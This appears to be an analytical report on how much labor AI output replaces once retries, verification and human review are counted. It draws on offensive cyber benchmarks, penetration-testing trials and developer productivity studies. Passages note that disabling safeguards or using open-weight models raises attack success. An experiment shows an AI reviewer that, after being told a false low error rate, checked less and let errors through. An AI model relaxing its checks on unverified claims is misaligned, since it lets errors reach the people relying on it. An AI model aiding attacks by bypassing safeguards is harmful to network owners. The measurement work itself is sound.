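Whether a retry is worth making depends on how much harm a wrong output does once someone has accepted it. Suppose the harm is four times the benefit of a correct output, for instance because a correct output saves 10 hours and a wrong one adds 40 hours of work later. Then another attempt is worth making only if an accepted output from it has at least an 80% chance of being valid, even if the attempt takes no time or money. With f = 5% and t = 1, p must be at least about 17%. In the two-kind model above, only the first attempt reaches the 80% threshold. If harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and the first two attempts would be worth making but the third would not. If the harm were ten times the benefit, even the first attempt would not be worth making.

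Stroebl and colleagues also measured this directly. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with its original tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to determine whether solutions were correct. For each model they generated 200 solutions per problem, shuffled them 1,000 times, and each time took the first one that passed the original tests. A correct solution scored 1, a wrong one incurred a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and finding no passing solution scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. For the Code Llama models, however, the share of false passes rose only slowly with more attempts, so the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low. The team could not explain the difference.

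In the same data, several weaker models could not match one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the solutions that passed the original tests were wrong. Most of this effect came from problems that had poor tests. The limit of five is not a general rule, because the tasks were short, the models are now old, and the study did not measure the practical consequences of wrong solutions.

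Better models make fewer mistakes, but a fixed set of tests catches a smaller share of them. Iyengar reanalyzed these solutions and found that f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. If p rose from 10% to 90% over the same range, the valid share would still rise, from 88% to 97%. But anyone who measures f on one model and reuses it for a stronger one will overestimate how well the tests catch mistakes.

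### Dividing a budget between attempts and checks

Computing power used for checking isn't available for more attempts. Iyengar's method sets this split using a pilot, typically 8 to 64 attempts per task on tasks with known answers. Tested on existing data from seven benchmarks, some version of it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best split in hindsight in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model or always checking as much as possible, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

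A check can lower the success rate when an agent has only one attempt. In one case, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues in a single attempt, but only 25.1% when a language model first screened the fixes and rejected those it considered less than 50% likely to be right. The model rejected some good fixes, and the agent had no second try. The method therefore used no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more. Under this scoring, submitting a wrong fix is no worse than submitting nothing. If a person has to read every fix, screening could save labor even with a single attempt.

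*Give Up to Get More* (2026) finds that giving hard tasks more attempts works only when the budget is large relative to the difficulty. Without a check to confirm successes, the best rule of this kind captured at least half of the possible gain on sets of tasks that a model mostly solves, but at most 13% on sets that it mostly fails. With a check, knowing which tasks a related model had solved helped much more. In one test, this knowledge raised the share solved from 14% to 27% with an average budget of 16 attempts per task. The gain depended on false acceptances being rare compared with the pass rate, the same condition that keeps the valid share high.

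### When a second check helps

If the errors of several checks are independent, each check multiplies the odds that an accepted output is valid by its own t/f. With p = 1% and f = 5%, the valid share of accepted outputs is 17% after one check, 80% after two and 99% after three. If the second check passes exactly the same wrong outputs as the first, the share stays at 17%.

Most pairs of checks are somewhere in between. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyzes the case where some errors are harder to spot than others and an output has to pass every check. The wrong outputs that pass the first check are mostly the ones that are hard to spot, so the second check catches a smaller share of the wrong outputs that reach it than the first did. In his main example, half of the outputs are correct, each check passes 30% of wrong ones, and the verdicts of any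 two checks on a wrong output have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Valid share if errors were independent | Valid share with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The same correlation in the p = 1% example would give a valid share of about 38% after two checks, instead of 80%. If one wrong output in a hundred passes every check of a given type, no number of such checks can raise the valid share above about 50% at p = 1%. Han's results are mathematical, and he tested them only on simulated data. In his model, adding a check helps only if, among the outputs that have passed so far, it passes correct ones more often than wrong ones. A check that tends to reject good but unusual work can lower the valid share.

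AI judges share many errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. If k judges have average correlation φ, they are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 here. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the task, since the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result on a benchmark of preferences between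 answers, where ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not get rid of the shared errors.

Asking the same judge again adds even less. *FUSE* (2026) shows that averaging repeated verdicts from one model removes the randomness but doesn't change the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct outputs and its accuracy on wrong ones).

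Whether a majority vote helps also depends on the subject. In Iyengar's data, eight AI judges assessed the same model's answers to competition math problems and graduate-level science questions. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong math answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the valid share barely changed. A third of the wrong math answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On the science questions, the vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions answered correctly by up to 4.8 percentage points. His rule is that a vote lowers the valid share if it increases the acceptance of wrong outputs by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

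These results support Catalini and colleagues' worry about AI checks on AI work. Han recommends a check that uses different evidence, such as running the program, which is unlikely to be wrong about the same outputs as a language model reading the code.

### How long a person should check

In GDPval's formula, review takes a fixed amount of time and catches every error. Lijo instead models review as a search that the reviewer can stop early. A draft contains one error with probability q. The time needed to find it is exponentially distributed with a mean of κ minutes, so the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing a found error takes r minutes, and a missed error adds L minutes later.

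Each additional minute of checking is less likely to turn up an error than the one before. It has a chance of (q/κ)e^(−V/κ) of finding one, which saves L − r minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when this expected saving falls to one minute, which happens at

V = κ ln(q/q\*), where q\* = κ/(L − r).

If q is below q\*, the reviewer should not check. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, r = 10 and L = 600, which means ten hours lost for each escaped error. These values put q\* at 0.85%.

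| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

As the model improves from 30% errors to 1%, the reviewer saves 17 minutes per draft, but just as many errors escape. With fewer errors to find, it makes sense to stop looking sooner, and this exactly offsets the improvement. Fewer errors escape only if checking gets easier, if escaped errors become more harmful relative to the effort of repairs, or if the model gets so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. The same reasoning applies when a machine check filters outputs first. At p = 10% in the earlier example, 31% of the outputs that reach the reviewer are wrong, which would justify about 18 minutes of checking for each.

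The exact offset depends on the assumptions. If the reviewer stops as soon as they find an error, slightly more errors get through with a better AI model, 0.84% at q = 2% compared with 0.60% at q = 30%. If the chance of finding an error does not follow the exponential curve, the formula for checking time no longer holds. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and drafts with more than one error, which would be a serious omission for vulnerability reports.

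A reviewer who trusts the model too much seems more productive. In Lijo's example, where the true error rate is 10% or 30%, a reviewer who believes it is a tenth of that appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. But ten times as many errors escape, and the total loss is 33.5 minutes once someone has dealt with them. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes.

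To skip review safely, a team needs to know that q is below q\*, which it can learn only by checking. After k thorough audits that find no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/k. To get this bound below 0.85%, it needs 352 consecutive audits without an error, all on the same kind of task. If an escaped error added 100 hours of work instead of ten, the team would need about 3,600. It would also have to repeat the audits for a new model.

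### An experiment with AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of this theory on AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from the quarterly reports of three companies, and he put one wrong figure into some of the drafts. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a financial statement at a time and needed nine lookups to check a whole draft. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

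In the main comparison, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) had a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and made none in 29 of the 40. A wrong figure then got through in nine of the 12 briefs that contained one, or 22.5% of all briefs. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes per brief for escaped errors. It would have saved time overall only if each escaped error counted as less than about 95 minutes.

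The reviewer missed the extra errors because it looked up less, not because it became less critical of what it saw. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. Instructing it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not help much, and errors still got through in 17.5% of briefs. Many of those reviews described the 3% as unverified but then checked nothing.

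The reviewer did not follow the formula for checking time, though. In a separate test with true error rates, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and switched from one to the other between error rates of 2% and 5%. Nine lookups find any error, so none escaped when it made all nine. The experiment therefore could not test the prediction that a better model leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged.

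The study tested one reviewer model and no people. The model was given the price of every lookup and every mistake, whereas human reviewers get tired, rarely know what an escaped error will cost, and may check a little even when they trust the source. The errors were also artificial. The drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made none of its own in 140 briefs. In a further test on 20 of its drafts, the reviewer checked every line and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the brief alone and cost 2.2 times as much. At a threshold of 4.5%, about 67 audits that found no errors would have justified dropping the review.

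## Success rates in offensive cyber benchmarks

Most offensive cyber benchmarks have reliable checks. The target contains a secret string, called a flag, and a model that submits it has almost certainly broken in. Evaluators can run a model hundreds of times and count the successes without reading any of its work, so p is easy to measure. Converting p into hours of skilled labor is harder. Evaluators usually do this with the time horizon, which is easy to misread.

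### Building a time horizon

An evaluator first gives each task a human time, either by timing experts or by asking them for an estimate. The model then attempts every task, ideally several times. The evaluator fits a falling curve to the results, with human time on the horizontal axis, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. METR does this with 228 software tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). The standard curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time t:

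p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h/4^(1/β), so a model whose success rate declines gradually has an 80% horizon far below its 50% horizon.

A horizon is a level of difficulty, not a quantity of labor replaced. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. Gross labor saved per attempt is t × p(t), which depends on the task's length, t, and the shape of the success curve, p(t). The table shows four invented models that all have a 50% horizon of 3 hours.

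| Curve | 80% horizon | Gross hours saved per attempt, 1-hour task | 3-hour task | 12-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.5 | 11 minutes | 0.63 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 45 minutes | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Logistic, β = 2 | 90 minutes | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Exponential | 58 minutes | 0.79 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

No model in this table saves 3 hours per attempt on a 3-hour task, because half the attempts fail. On 12-hour tasks, the saving varies more than fivefold between models with the same 50% horizon. The full curve is therefore more useful for labor estimates than the 50% horizon alone, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also calls it the more complete summary. The choice of curve matters less for ranking models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both logistic and exponential curves to results on a set of math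 and programming puzzles, and they produced similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. It adds that horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks. If the baseline experts had taken twice as long, every horizon would double without any change in the models.

### When a model stops failing

AISI estimates the length of task that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025 it estimated that this time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

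At that point the test suite ran short of hard tasks. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth after AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, there are too few failures to show where success starts to fall, so AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable over time by holding their scores down, but a labor estimate should use the success rate at whatever budget an attacker would choose.

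For tasks of up to 12 hours, then, failed attempts now reduce the estimate of labor replaced by almost nothing, at least on work similar to the suite's tasks. Most of the remaining uncertainty is in how long the tasks take humans. AISI timed only a few experts on the six longest tasks, and if one of its 12-hour tasks actually takes 6 hours, the labor replaced is half as much even at a success rate of 100%.

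### More tokens or another try?

The Australian group Lyptus Research applied METR's method to 291 offensive security tasks, with help from ten professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of roughly three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

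The study clearly improves on the version Peters published in June 2025, which put the best models' horizon at 6 minutes. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) lists the earlier version's faults: each model had one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions. The new human times are still partly estimates. *Import AI 452* describes them as "calibrated by" the ten professionals, and the project's funding page, Manifund's *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*, puts payments to the experts at about $10,000. At $100 an hour, that buys 100 hours, probably too few for professionals to work through every task.

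The 10.5-hour figure needs more caution than the 3.1-hour one. An unsigned summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists no task longer than 6.8 hours. If that is right, the 10.5 hours comes from extending the fitted curve past the longest task. The summary also reports that the researchers reran only the tasks GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, so those tasks got a second try as well as more tokens.

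The second try could account for a good part of the gain. If the extra tokens made no difference and the two tries were independent, the share of tasks solved would rise from p to 1 − (1 − p)², which reaches 50% where p is 29%. On a logistic curve with β = 1, this alone would move the horizon from 3.1 to 7.5 hours. The real effect of the retry is surely smaller, because a model tends to fail the same tasks again, and some of the first runs may have run out of tokens. Still, the increase from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is best read as the combined effect of a bigger budget and another attempt. AISI also found that larger token limits raised its horizon estimates considerably, which is good evidence that budgets matter by themselves.

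Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found in its *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3 Codex did well on narrow, clearly defined tasks. But despite its time horizon of several hours, the model completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which requires whole attacks from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates on that benchmark for two newer models, 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

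In the same report's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of "easy" challenges, 30% of "medium" ones, 39% of "hard" ones and none of the "elite" ones. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (17% on hard, 15% on medium) did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so these labels would be a poor substitute for human completion times. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges at least once, which is a pass@k figure rather than a per-attempt rate.

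### Whole attacks, attempt by attempt

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to chain many steps together. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system. AISI reported that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview (a version saved further along in development) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

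If attempts are independent, the average number needed for one success is 1/p, where p is the success rate. That is 1.7 attempts for The Last Ones and 3.3 for Cooling Tower. A 90% chance of success would require three attempts on the first and seven on the second. But ten attempts are too few to estimate p precisely. Cooling Tower's 3 successes in 10 attempts are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so the average number of attempts needed could be as low as 1.5 or as high as 15. The earlier checkpoint had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and the improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be due to chance.

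Tokens can also be spent on longer runs instead of more attempts. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that progress through the ranges grew with the logarithm of the token budget. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised progress by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off, and required no extra skill from the operator. With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps of the corporate attack. Ten such runs cost about as much as one run with 100 million tokens, but most of them would repeat the same early steps. One long run is therefore a better use of tokens when a model never finishes a long chain on a small budget. Retries become worthwhile once the budget per run is large enough for some runs to reach the end.

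Both kinds of spending look lower on a cyber range than they would on a real network, because each new attempt starts on a fresh copy of the range, with no defender who remembers the previous attempt.

### What an unfinished attack is worth

The best single run in AISI's comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equates to roughly 6 of the 14 hours a human expert would need for the whole attack. The run therefore covered 69% of the steps but only about 43% of the hours. An expert would need an average of about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. An analyst who valued every step equally would credit the model with 9.6 hours, about 60% too much.

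Even the 6-hour estimate may be too high, depending on who takes over. An expert who picks up where the model stopped has 8 hours of work left, plus the time it takes to find out what the model did. If that handover takes an hour, the run has saved 5 hours. If it takes more than 6, starting over would have been quicker. A novice who cannot do the last ten steps gains nothing from the first 22, unless partial access to the network is useful in itself. Those last steps are also the harder ones, since they take an expert longest. Lijo raised the same question about failed office work.

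The 22 steps were also the best result of many runs, so a typical run should be credited with less. Average step counts can also hide how rarely a model finishes. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* gives averages of 22 steps for the first Mythos Preview checkpoint and 16 for Opus 4.6. These averages are fairly close, even though Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of its ten runs and Opus 4.6 never did. The three complete runs account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average.

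Partial credit is useful for tracking progress before a model can complete any attack. For labor estimates, it seems safer to count a completed attack as the full time a human would need for it, and to give an unfinished one credit only if someone is available to finish it.

### Zero Energy

By December the success rates on AISI's older ranges were out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, the network of a fictional research company with stronger security controls. AISI had planted a weak route into The Last Ones, but it did not deliberately plant one in this range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

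| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate under these conditions is above 78% with 95% confidence. Retries hardly matter at that rate. Headlines led with GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but a user who starts a single run should expect a time and cost closer to the median.

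*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several conditions from the technical report that favored the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, ran entirely on the company's own machines and had no real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that AISI considers this close to starting with a foothold inside the network.

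Some of these test conditions make the task harder. The models had no internet access, and a smaller network offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" and thinks larger budgets, better tools around the model or human guidance could improve performance.

Converting this result into labor requires knowing how long a skilled person or team would take to break in. The five-month human figure that circulated in the press is how long AISI took to design, build and secure the range, as Thesis9 points out. Dividing it by five hours therefore compares the time spent building the range with the time spent breaking into it. Until experts attempt the range themselves, there is no human time to multiply by the success rate, even though that rate is near 100%. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

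### Success at a fixed price

Time limits and numbers of attempts differ so much between benchmarks that their success rates are hard to compare. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) stops every task after two hours, but every successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took longer than that. It also reports pass@3, and a pass@3 of 60% could come from a per-attempt success rate of only 26%.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of 39 challenges from Cybench, a set of professional capture-the-flag tasks. They capped spending on each run, at $2.10 for most models, and counted any run that exceeded the cap as a failure.

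| Model | Cap per run | Success rate | Runs refused | Published cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 of 117 | – |

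The published cost per solved challenge seems to be the bill for all three rounds divided by the average number of challenges solved in one round. For someone who pays for each attempt, the cost per successful run is about a third of that. GPT-5.5's runs cost $42.47 in total, including failures, and 110 of them succeeded, so each success cost about 39 cents.

Additional successes cost more than the first ones. Raising DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10 produced 12 more successful runs and added $18.45 to the total cost, or about $1.54 per extra success, compared with an average of $0.34 under the lower cap. Both amounts are trivial next to an expert's wages, so for hacking tasks of this size, the cost of failed attempts hardly affects the labor estimate as long as a flag distinguishes them from successes.

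Refusals matter much more. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second-worst in the table, but it solved all 11 runs it did not refuse, and all of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals. Kassianik and colleagues accordingly attribute Fable 5's zero to its policy filter and do not treat it as evidence that the model lacks the ability. Refusals differ from wrong answers because retrying is unlikely to help much if the safeguard blocks the same request each time, while a user with approved access or an open-weight model may never encounter one. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused nothing. The value of p for GPT-5.6 Sol on these tasks therefore depends on the user's access. It is about 9% for an ordinary user and might be close to 100% for someone without the safeguards.

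The same study tested defensive work by having models search logs to answer 31 questions about two past security incidents. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the available points. Larger budgets made little difference. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The absolute scores are too high, since models could answer a substantial share of the questions without looking at the logs, probably because the dataset has been public since 2017.

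### The hours that a flag leaves out

The defensive questions came with an answer key. In a live incident there is none, so an analyst has to read the model's conclusion and decide whether the evidence supports it. Kassianik and colleagues leave this review time out of their costs. The omission is harmless for the offensive tasks, where a correct flag confirms success, but on the defensive tasks review could easily cost more than everything they counted. Even ten minutes of an analyst's time at $60 an hour costs $10, about five times the maximum most models could spend on a question.

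Some results are also harder to check in offensive work outside a benchmark, because there is no flag to confirm success. An intruder can easily confirm control of a machine, but has to judge which files are worth stealing. Checking takes less time in a benchmark partly because people decided in advance what would count as success.

Researchers also did some of the attacker's preparation. *AgentCyberRange* provided additional tools, chosen based on its researchers' penetration testing experience, and written instructions for using them. In Zero Energy, the models received a stated goal and a working attack machine connected to the target network. Benchmarks rarely record how long such setup took or how long people spent watching runs and restarting broken ones. Those hours matter little for a capability test, but an estimate of net labor saved has to include them.

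The largest gap in these tests is the lack of active defenders. AISI's two older ranges were undefended, and Zero Energy had nobody to act on its alarms. The 12 out of 12 result therefore doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against a defended network. Nor do these ranges test Heelan's point that one wrong action on a live network can end the operation. RAND points out that tests of offense alone also ignore the help that AI gives defenders. AISI plans to add active defenses to its ranges.

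## Trials that timed people and AI on the same work

A real network has no flag to capture, so a person has to judge each of an agent's reports. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, measured how often such reports are valid. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for vulnerabilities in a large university's computer science networks, with about 8,000 machines. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work over four days. The team's own agent, ARTEMIS, consists of a supervising model, sub-agents that do the probing, and a module that tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, and the team scored the first ten hours.

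| | Reports | Valid share | Cost per hour | Cost per valid finding | Cost per valid finding with an hour of triage per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | $18 | $30 | $141 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 82% | $59 | $66 | $139 |
| Ten professionals | 71 | 97% | $60 | $87 | $149 |

The 82% valid share and the $18 hourly cost in the paper's abstract belong to different versions of the AI. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid reports, and the other two had one rejected report each. The $60 an hour is the average pay of a US penetration tester. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures, assuming that every professional worked the full ten hours and that whoever triages the reports also earns $60 an hour.

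### Who checked the reports

Participants sent their findings to the research group, which worked with the university's IT staff to triage and patch them. The cost analysis leaves out the time this took and covers only what the models' providers charged. An hour of triage per report, an invented figure, would be enough to erase the GPT-5 version's price advantage over the more expensive version. At about 70 minutes per report, it would also stop being cheaper than the professionals, because almost half of the triage time goes to worthless reports.

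All of these reports had passed ARTEMIS's own reproduction step. Of the five rejected reports from the GPT-5 version, one was a duplicate and three concerned web pages built with the same toolkit. In another kind of mistake, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server returned "200 OK". The server had sent it back to the login page, which a person using a browser would have noticed at once.

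Supervision also took time. A member of the research team watched every agent run and could stop it, while someone from the IT department monitored the network. The professionals needed about 1.4 hours per valid finding, so at that rate the GPT-5 version's six findings would have taken them 8.7 hours and the other version's nine would have taken 13. Subtracting ten hours of watching would leave a net loss for the GPT-5 version and a saving of three hours for the other, before any triage. But the watchers were computer science students, whose time is less scarce than a professional's, and they were there to protect a live network, a precaution an attacker might skip.

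These estimates treat all findings as equal, but the findings differed in severity and technical difficulty. When Lin and colleagues scored them on both, the more expensive version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, and the cheaper one came seventh. Rejected reports scored zero without a penalty, so the ranking does not reflect the time they wasted. ARTEMIS also missed a serious vulnerability that eight of the professionals found, because exploiting it required a graphical interface. But both versions broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page.

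The team then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. It found the intended vulnerability in 8 of 20 runs of up to two hours. In most of the other runs, it submitted something else. When the hints were vague, it often submitted many such reports, which described only minor or unexploitable flaws. Someone would still have to read these reports, even the accurate ones.

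### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial that counted review time. The 16 developers in the trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real issues, such as bugs to fix and features to add, which took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each issue. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

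The developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning researchers forecast reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Developers did not have to use AI on the AI-allowed issues, so they were choosing a tool that slowed them down. Becker and colleagues think overoptimism is part of the reason. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study.

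The researchers labeled developers' activities in screen recordings at a resolution of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle for a somewhat larger share of their time than without AI. They spent a smaller share writing code and searching for information.

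If these shares hold for the whole sample, an issue that takes 100 minutes without AI takes 119 with it, including about 11 minutes of review and 5 of waiting. Without the review and waiting, it would still take about 104 minutes. Review therefore accounts for much of the slowdown but not all of it, and the remaining work, including prompting, was no faster than resolving the issue without AI.

Eleven minutes is also much less than the 27 per 100 that review took in GDPval, where graders read finished deliverables. These developers wrote part of the code themselves and discarded much of the AI's, accepting fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. After rejecting one, they either tried another prompt or gave up and undid the changes. One developer lost at least an hour this way before solving the issue by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and all said they had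 to modify it.

The developers' times include the changes they made after a colleague reviewed the code. These changes took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial therefore measures some of the rework that timing only the first draft would miss, but not the colleague's time.

The 19% slowdown is now out of date as a measure of how AI affects developers' speed. The models are from the first half of 2025, and the setting was hard for them. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the slowdown was greater on issues that developers already knew how to handle. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the developers' beliefs about their speed and the measured result still matters. It is a reason to be careful with surveys like the one in which 86% of Claude users told Anthropic that AI made them faster.

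### 19% or 24%?

Lijo reanalyzed the trial's public data and found that it supports a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how the times are averaged. The 19% figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which averages the proportional change per issue, while the 24% figure comes from comparing total hours.

If AI halves the time for one 2-hour issue and doubles it for another, the proportional changes cancel out, but the total rises from 4 hours to 5, or 25%. Something similar happened in the trial, where times varied more when AI was allowed. Lijo calculates that this extra spread alone would raise 18.8% to about 23%. Labor replaced is measured in total hours, so 24% is the better figure here.

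The raw totals differ by 34%, which Becker and colleagues also report. By chance, the AI-allowed issues were harder, with forecast completion times 9% longer on average. The 19% and 24% estimates are both adjusted for this.

Neither average shows how often AI helped. Developers did each issue only once, with AI or without, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on as few as 3% of the issues or as many as 82%. He also finds that with only 16 developers, the evidence for any slowdown is borderline. His own interval for the 19% slowdown runs from just below zero to 42%, and detecting an effect of 10% would have required about 1,350 issues.

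### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. The trial covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. When AI was allowed, tasks took returning developers 18% less time and new developers 4% less, but both uncertainty intervals include zero. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimates an overall speedup of 6%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

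The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). One developer avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

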